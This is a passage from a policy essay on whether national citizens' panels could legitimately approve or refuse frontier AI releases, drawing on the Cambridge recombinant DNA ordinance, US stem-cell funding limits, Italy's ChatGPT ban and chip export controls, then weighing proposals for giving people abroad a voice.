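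The board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The council voted 9–0 in February 1977 to adopt these conditions in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Laboratories had to train their staff, put an outside community representative on their safety committees, and try to check whether experimental organisms were surviving in workers' intestines. P3 experiments had to use organisms that the NIH had certified as unlikely to spread. The ordinance banned anything more hazardous, set a fine of $200 a day, and let the city close a laboratory that broke the rules.

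*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) quotes the board's statement that the possible loss of researchers or funding "was never an issue in the deliberations".

Some research moved elsewhere. Harvard's biologists borrowed space at MIT, Cold Spring Harbor and more distant places until the university finished its new laboratory. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, worried about delays, took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research centre. But nobody appears to have measured what share of the research moved.

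### Where the biotechnology companies settled

Gilbert also co-founded Biogen, which was headquartered in Switzerland and spread its laboratories across several countries so that no single city or government could stop its work. In 1980 it nevertheless chose Cambridge for its American laboratory. Scheffler found in its internal documents that it did so because its scientific advisers wanted to be near MIT or Harvard, and because its managers thought that Cambridge had already had its fight over DNA while neighbouring cities had not. The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality, Cambridge Style* (1980) reports that company officials also expected Cambridge residents to understand that the laboratory was "not a monster plant".

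Cambridge had accidentally repealed its DNA rules in 1978, and Biogen worked with the city to restore and revise them. The company accepted inspections and fees but objected to an annual permit review, which could have closed its site after it had spent millions of dollars there. The city agreed to an annual inspection instead.

Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on DNA research. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and the city seemed ready to ban the research. The company then tried Boston, met more opposition, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. Greater Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research, and by 2024 ninety of its communities had passed DNA regulations.

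Feldman and Lowe (*Consensus from Controversy*, 2008) argue that Cambridge's ordinance, the most restrictive in the country, helped keep the biotech industry in the city. Banks and property developers valued rules that were unlikely to change. But the universities may explain more of the growth than the rules do. Many founders worked at them, and MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) also cites the supply of local talent. Some companies in California did avoid regulation. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared public demands for rules elsewhere, and Berkeley-based Cetus put its DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville.

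The Cambridge case is good evidence that citizen control does not always drive an industry away. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a panel refused, because the board allowed most of the research and the companies could work within its conditions. The case also suggests that a panel that votes on every model may push developers abroad more than one that sets lasting conditions, because each vote would be like the permit review that Biogen resisted.

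### Limits on stem-cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into many kinds of tissue, but scientists had to destroy embryos to obtain them. Until March 2009, researchers could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed when Bush set the limits, though they could still use private or state money for other lines.

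*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the policy's effect by counting later papers that cited early stem-cell discoveries. For comparison, it did the same for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes, discovered at about the same time but not affected by the policy. American stem-cell research fell 35–40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003, and output then recovered, led by elite universities and by Americans working with foreign partners.

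Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted publications through 2010 and found no significant effect on total American output. They also compared countries with permissive policies to those with restrictive ones.

| Where the authors worked | Share of human embryonic stem-cell papers | Share of other stem-cell papers | Share of RNA interference papers |
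|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Permissive countries, such as Britain and China | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Restrictive countries, such as Germany and Japan | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The restrictive countries did much less of this research than their strength in similar fields would suggest. That does not prove the research moved abroad. If German scientists had simply stopped, the permissive countries' share would have risen even if scientists there did no more than before.

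Other evidence does suggest some movement abroad. American stem-cell scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Some people working in regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave their countries an opening. People fear the same response from a rival AI developer.

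Few scientists seem to have emigrated. *Scientists Worry About Bush Stem Cell Policy* reports that Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher, was leaving San Francisco for Cambridge, England. A survey in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* found that stem-cell scientists were relatively mobile, especially in restrictive American states. But publication records show only a brief rise in departures from the United States in 2003, small enough to be due to chance.

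Money from other American sources probably kept many stem-cell researchers in the country. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. Among stem-cell researchers outside California who moved to a new city, the share who chose California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell back. If a panel's refusal applied throughout the host country, an AI developer would have no such alternative, so it would have more reason to consider moving abroad.

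### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT and late releases in the EU

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The company restored access four weeks later, after adding an age check, more privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that disguise a user's location. Some of the recovery may have come from programmers who returned to their old methods, but many people evidently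 found a way around the ban.

Companies have also released AI products late in the EU or withheld them. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after the Irish data regulator asked for more information. Apple released its AI features on iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU the following April, a delay it blamed on EU competition law. Meta's 2024 licence for its Llama 3.2 models that interpret images excluded companies based in the EU, though people there could still use products that other companies built with the models.

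These dates show that Europeans waited, but they don't show that regulation caused the whole delay. Companies often launch products in stages, and a company that dislikes a law has reason to blame it for a delay.

In all these cases, developers kept building and selling their products elsewhere. If the host country's panel could only block sales at home, the developer could still release the risky model in other countries, and the patients in Nairobi would gain almost nothing. Make Sunsets moved its balloon launches from Mexico to the United States in much the same way. To protect the patients, the panel's refusal would have to bind the company wherever it offered the model.

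### Chinese developers and chips abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers responded partly by using American-designed chips in data centres in other countries. Their engineers could stay in China and send the work over the internet.

The US government has tried to close such routes one at a time. In January 2026 the American export-control agency, BIS, told applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users with links to China and some other countries. It also required the buyers to screen out unauthorised users. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May confirming that a 2023 licence requirement also covers exports to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

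A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

It is too early to measure the rule's effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. This is only a forecast, but it suggests that data centres abroad had replaced much of the computing power that export controls had denied the company.

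This case differs from a panel's refusal because the United States was restricting another country's developers. It still shows that computing can move abroad without the engineers, that a government may take years to close the gaps in its rules, and that a country with influence over the supply of chips can restrict work done abroad. If the United States were the host country, it could make training the same model elsewhere difficult for a restrained developer, but most countries could not. Using chip controls against rivals might also make them less willing to agree to joint limits.

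### Moving a developer and copying a model

A frontier AI developer would find it harder to move abroad than Maniatis did. He needed a laboratory bench, whereas a developer needs thousands of scarce chips, a lot of electricity and a data centre that may take years to build. There are few frontier developers, so a government can watch them closely. Its laws can still bind a company that rents computers abroad, as long as the company has offices, staff or customers at home.

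An AI model is much easier to copy than a steel mill. A finished model is a set of files that a thief or a departing employee could take abroad in hours. Rivals can also train their own models on a released model's answers, a method called distillation. Refusing a release makes distillation harder because outsiders cannot question the model, but it does not prevent theft or stop rivals from making the same discoveries themselves.

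In the first year after a refusal, rivals catching up would probably matter more than the developer moving abroad. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023*, compared models' scores across many benchmarks and found that the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. The estimate dates from January 2026, so the current gap may be different. It also compares only released models, and developers may have stronger unreleased ones.

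The gap limits a refusal's effect more for some dangers than for others. Suppose a single model anywhere would give attackers everything they need, and the danger is the same in every month such a model is available. If a Chinese developer released a comparable model seven months after the panel's refusal, the refusal would remove 58% of the danger over the first year and 29% over the first two. But if the models could fail independently, the refusal would still prevent the host country's model from adding its own risk after the Chinese release.

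The gap could also change after a refusal. It might grow if the rival had relied on distillation, or shrink if the rival won the refused model's customers. The panel would therefore need to know both how many months behind rivals were and how they had closed the gap in the past.

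## Proposals for giving foreigners a part in the decision

If a national panel's refusal lasts only until rivals catch up, it protects people abroad for a few months, while an approval exposes them to a risk without asking them. Several proposals try to solve one or both problems by bringing other countries into the decision. For the patients in Nairobi, it matters whether they could have been selected, whether anyone entitled to act for them authorised the design, whether the design can stop a release, and whether it still works if China or the United States stays out.

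### Foreign seats on a national panel

The host country could add foreign members on its own. If its legislature kept the panel at 150 members but filled 50 of the seats by a worldwide lottery, a person abroad would have about a one in 159 million chance of a seat, compared with one in 3.4 million for a resident. The panel would have about a 30% chance of including at least one Kenyan.

The voting rule matters more than the number of seats. If 76 votes are enough, the 100 residents can approve a model even if every foreign member objects. If the law also requires a majority of the 50 foreign members, 25 of them can block it. A group of that size would be a fairly reliable check. Even if only 60% of informed people abroad would refuse the model, a random sample of 50 would have a majority for approval only about 6% of the time.

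Nobody abroad would have authorised these members, so their approval would still not be consent, though the lack of authorisation would matter much less if they objected. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle, because about nine of the 50 members would be Chinese and an American government would hesitate to show them how a frontier model works. If it excluded them, it could no longer say that everyone at risk had a chance of being selected. The panel would also have no power over Chinese developers.

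In a related proposal published by Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggest that a citizens' assembly with members from all over the world replace OpenAI's appointed board or sit alongside it. A board can stop a release without a new law or treaty, but it may find its formal powers hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but investors and most of the staff objected, and he was back within five days. Board members chosen by lottery, with no allies in the industry, would probably find it even harder to resist such pressure.

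### The same question in several countries

Several countries could each hold their own panel instead of sharing one, and ask every panel the same question with the same evidence. Kenya's parliament, for example, would authorise Kenya's panel, which would give it some right to answer for Kenyans.

The countries would need a rule for combining their panels' answers. If a release needed every panel's approval, and each panel had an independent 90% chance of approving, ten panels would all approve 35% of the time and fifty would do so 0.5% of the time. Requiring unanimity among many countries would therefore come close to a ban. The rule could instead require approval from countries with more than half the world's people, but then the seven most populous countries, which do not include Kenya, could approve a release on their own. Each panel could also decide only for its own market, but refusing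 a release would not protect a country from a cyberattack or a disease that began elsewhere.

Matched panels in the United States and China would cover most leading developers. However, the Chinese government could choose its panel's witnesses and punish members who displeased it, and Americans would have little way to check whether it had. The panels could still bind American developers if China stayed out, but they would have few frontier developers to bind if the United States did.

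Getting fifty legislatures to pass compatible laws before the next model was ready would be much harder than paying for the panels. If each panel cost $5 million, fifty would cost $250 million, about 0.3% of the $78 billion that residents gained from the release in an earlier example.

### Landemore's three-tier plan

Landemore would ideally hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible and finish with a global assembly, but she doubts there is time. Her August 2026 plan therefore starts with a faster stage, and slower, more careful stages are then used to correct its results.

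The process would begin with companies using their AI chatbots to ask users what AI should do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. AI models would condense the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months, with separate results for each region so that disagreements stayed visible. People would then discuss the draft online, helped by AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the text. Landemore sees the UN as the natural body to convene that assembly.

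She would start with the companies because nobody else can reach so many people at once. OpenAI, Google and Meta each reported roughly a billion monthly users. Even if nobody used more than one service, their users would make up only about 36% of humanity. More than two billion people do not use the internet at all, and ChatGPT and Gemini are not officially available in mainland China.

Landemore concedes that a text based on "a massive but possibly unrepresentative fraction of humanity" would have "limited legitimacy". She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions instead of throwing them out. This is a reasonable defence of a draft that people can revise, but it would be a poor defence of approving a dangerous model based on that draft, because the people left out could not correct a catastrophe afterwards.

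Landemore also worries about the models that would write the summaries. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. A model that summarised Kenyans' answers might skew them towards its own values. Landemore suggests having several models debate the text to leave a record of the positions they dropped, but she accepts that a few companies would still control all of the models.

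The finished constitution could not stop a release. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. She expects countries that refuse to take part to lose benefits, such as access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. That threat has little force against the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips, or against China, because the United States already denies it those chips.

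### The Citizens' Track and the UN

Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public influence over data and AI, set out five options for worldwide deliberation in September 2024. Citizens could review the results of AI summits and scientific reports, or sit in an independent global assembly. Organisers could also hold linked dialogues around the world, collect views through a technology-based "collective intelligence" process, or add AI as a topic to deliberations already planned on other subjects. Adding AI to an existing assembly would be the quickest option because it needs no new lottery, but the members would have less time to discuss AI.

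This work contributed to the Citizens' Track campaign, according to Connected by Data's *Tim weeknotes* (2026). The campaign published its white paper on 6 July 2026, the day the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. Davies and his co-authors want community assemblies around the world to send their conclusions to international meetings, which would set aside a place to consider them. As evidence that this is feasible, they cite more than 80 public exercises on AI. These involved over 200,000 people from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026).

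So far the UN has given the campaign a hearing but little else. The launch was an official side event at the Dialogue, which drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs then named: AI's promise and its wider effects; the gaps between countries; human rights and the protection of children; and international cooperation. None mentions citizen panels. The closest is a call for "multistakeholder engagement", which usually means companies, charities and experts.

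The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the campaigners hope that hundreds of community assemblies will contribute to it. In September 2026 they held workshops to design a toolkit for these assemblies. At the end of July, however, Connected by Data had no dedicated budget for the next steps.

Even a well-funded Citizens' Track would have no power over a release, because the Dialogue is, according to the United Nations (2026), a place where governments and others discuss cooperation and share good practice. The patients in Nairobi would have a chance of taking part only if somebody organised an assembly near them.

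### The case for staying local

Stefaan Verhulst, co-founder of the GovLab, a New York research centre, and Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, think campaigners should spend less effort on a global assembly. In *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence* (2025), they point out that no public authority "with teeth" exists at world level to carry out such an assembly's decisions. They also complain that global exercises produce recommendations too vague to use, citing the 2021 climate assembly.

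They would put the money into local and regional assemblies instead. Local people know how AI will affect their own hospitals and schools, and they are more likely to trust a process they can watch. A city council or a university can also act on what its assembly recommends. The GovLab has collected 153 examples of local AI governance.

This argument is persuasive for most uses of AI. An assembly in Nairobi could decide how much the city's hospitals should rely on a particular model and whether they need paper records as a backup. The 2026 food and climate assembly has since shown that a world assembly can be more specific than the 2021 one, but that does not affect the point about enforcement.

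A local rule against buying a frontier model would not stop an attacker from using the model to attack Nairobi's hospitals. Local assemblies therefore cannot replace a decision in the host country, but an assembly in Nairobi could tell Kenya's government what to demand when the host country consults that government.

Verhulst and Chwalisz are open to some forms of cross-border deliberation. For EU policy, they suggest national assemblies that share a common question, or assemblies of people from across the EU. In both cases, an authority above the assemblies can act on the results, but the world has no such authority for AI.

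### Promises that depend on what others do

A national panel can take account of other countries without giving any foreigner a seat. It might decide that its own country will hold back its most dangerous models as long as rival countries do the same. Such a conditional policy suits a stag hunt, a situation in which each country wants to restrain its developers if it can count on its rival to do so too.

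The wording needs care, because if two countries each promise to pause only once the other has paused, neither ever starts. They could avoid this by agreeing on a date and a minimum number of participants. The Paris Agreement on climate change similarly took effect only after at least 55 countries, accounting for at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. But the developer could release the model while governments were still negotiating, and the patients in Nairobi would be exposed.

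Alternatively, the host country could start its pause at once and end it if a rival released a comparable model. That would protect the patients for at least as long as the rival took to catch up, but the host country would lose its lead. China would not have to sign anything, and releases are easy to observe. A rival could still improve its models in private without breaking the arrangement, then overtake everyone in a week. Officials might have to respond before a new panel could meet, so the panel should decide in advance what they may do, as Xiyue recommends for emergencies.

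A panel could also approve the model on the condition that the governments of most of the people at risk agree first. The host country would then have permission from institutions with some authority to give it, at least where those governments answer to their people. The host country should not treat a government's failure to reply as agreement.

### A witness that rivals could trust

Conditional promises work only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping them. In their September 2026 essay, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly to help with this. They see a race among American companies within a larger race between the United States and China. The companies resist binding rules at home by arguing that China would win, an excuse they would lose if the race between the two countries ended.

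Landemore and Tang think both races are stag hunts, so they believe that stopping them requires assurance among the racers rather than a world regulator with powers of coercion. One of the two things needed for that assurance is technical verification, meaning that someone looks inside the laboratories to check what they are doing. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, which is a start, but the companies also define the risk thresholds that these evaluators apply.

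The other requirement is a witness that all sides find credible. For this role, Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments. Evaluators would supply the technical findings, with the assembly adding the independence that evaluators working for a company lack.

The assembly's members could not check the findings themselves, but they could make it harder for anyone to rig the checking. For example, the United States and China could each nominate evaluators, and the assembly could choose among them, question them in public, and report whether the evaluators agreed. A government that distrusted the other side's experts might put some trust in an assembly that included its own citizens and whose members nobody had handpicked.

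In the earlier stag hunt, a country does better by pacing only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will pace. Suppose it is 50% sure before the witness reports that the rival is pacing. If the witness is right 60% of the time, whether or not the rival is pacing, the country becomes 60% sure and still races. If the witness is right 90% of the time, it becomes 90% sure and paces. A country that starts at 30% needs a witness who is right more than 82% of the time. An honest assembly with poor access to the laboratories might not be accurate enough to change a country's decision.

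An assembly would also struggle to stay independent of governments. Of 105 members drawn in proportion to population, about 18 would be Chinese and four American, and all 105 would go home to governments with a strong interest in what they had said. Governments also control access to the data centres. North Korea expelled the UN's nuclear inspectors in 2002, and an assembly without a treaty behind it would be easier to turn away than those inspectors were.

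If China kept the witness out, the assembly could still report on American laboratories. China might slow down if it learned that the Americans really were limiting their pace, but the report would not reassure the Americans about China. An agreement has some support within the industry, where more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown.

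### Paying for the risk

The last design leaves the decision with the host country but makes its developer pay for the danger abroad. Space law already works partly this way. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite must pay for the damage it does on the ground in another country, even if the state took every precaution. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million in 1981, after a nuclear-powered satellite broke up over the Canadian north.

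Liability after the event would hardly deter a developer from risking a catastrophe. The deaths of 8.3 million people would cost $83 trillion, and a developer worth $1 trillion could pay only about 1.2% of that before it went bankrupt.

Charging the developer before the release would avoid this problem. If the risk of failure is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $83 billion, or $10 for each person in the world. That is slightly more than the $78 billion the host country stood to gain, so a developer that had to pay it would probably cancel the release. At a risk of one in a million, the charge would be only $83 million. Kenya's share of the $83 billion would be about $570 million, which would buy many backup systems for hospitals.

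The charge depends on the estimate of the risk, so the developer would have an incentive to argue for a low one. Payment also doesn't amount to permission unless the recipient can refuse it. A man who stores explosives against his neighbour's wall cannot make it acceptable by pushing money through the letterbox. If Kenya's government could stop the release by refusing the payment, accepting it would amount to consent by an authorised representative, but few host countries would offer such a deal.

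### Power, speed and capture

| Design | Did people at risk abroad have a chance of selection? | Who authorises it? | Can it stop a release? | What if China or the US stays out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign seats on a national panel | Yes, a very small one | The host country only | Yes, if foreign members have a separate vote | It still binds the host country's developers |
| Matched national panels | Yes, in countries that take part | Each country's own institutions | Yes, where national law says so | It binds only developers in the other countries |
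| Landemore's three-tier plan | Yes in the final assembly, but only users in the chatbot stage | Nobody yet, though the UN could convene the final assembly | No | It can go ahead, with less influence |
| Citizens' Track | Only near a community assembly | Nobody yet | No | It can go ahead, with less influence |
| Local assemblies | Yes, for local decisions | Local or regional authorities | No, only local use | They work as before |
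| Conditional promise by a national panel | No | The host country only | Yes, while the condition holds | It may lapse or never begin |
| Landemore and Tang's witness | Yes, if the lottery is worldwide | Nobody yet | No, but it can support promises that do | It can reassure one side only |
| Payment for risk abroad | No | The host country, and any government free to refuse | Only by making it too expensive | Developers elsewhere do not pay |

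The designs that can stop a release all rely on national law, while those that draw members from the whole world mostly have no legal backing. Foreign seats with a separate vote are the main exception. One willing country could set them up, giving people abroad a chance of selection and a veto. The host country would give up control and get very little in return, which may be why no country appears close to doing it.

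Most of these designs are also slower than the industry. Landemore's chatbot consultation might take months and her full plan several years, and the UN's two Dialogues are ten months apart. The host country could save time by recruiting and briefing foreign members before any particular model was ready, much as Frazier proposes for a national council.

The greatest danger in the fastest design is capture. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. If OpenAI hosted the consultation, a company whose chief executive had already taken that view would be asking the public how much risk to accept. It could bias the result without falsifying any answers, by choosing a favourable question or having the chatbot mention cures for cancer before cyberattacks.

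Companies can also lose interest. In 2023 Landemore advised an OpenAI programme that paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of gathering public views. She says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. In the same year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. A model that followed them was less biased in some areas. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) called this experiment and Meta's forums initial steps. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its models that a small internal team had written with advice from outside experts and the model itself, without consulting the public.

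The Citizens' Track is less exposed to this kind of pressure because its seed money came from the University of Sheffield, the Swiss foreign ministry and two smaller organisations. However, it is short of funds. A host country could fund organisers through a levy on developers, spent by an independent body, so that no company could withdraw the money. A levy of one-thousandth of the $78 billion gain would raise $78 million, enough for fifteen panels at $5 million each.
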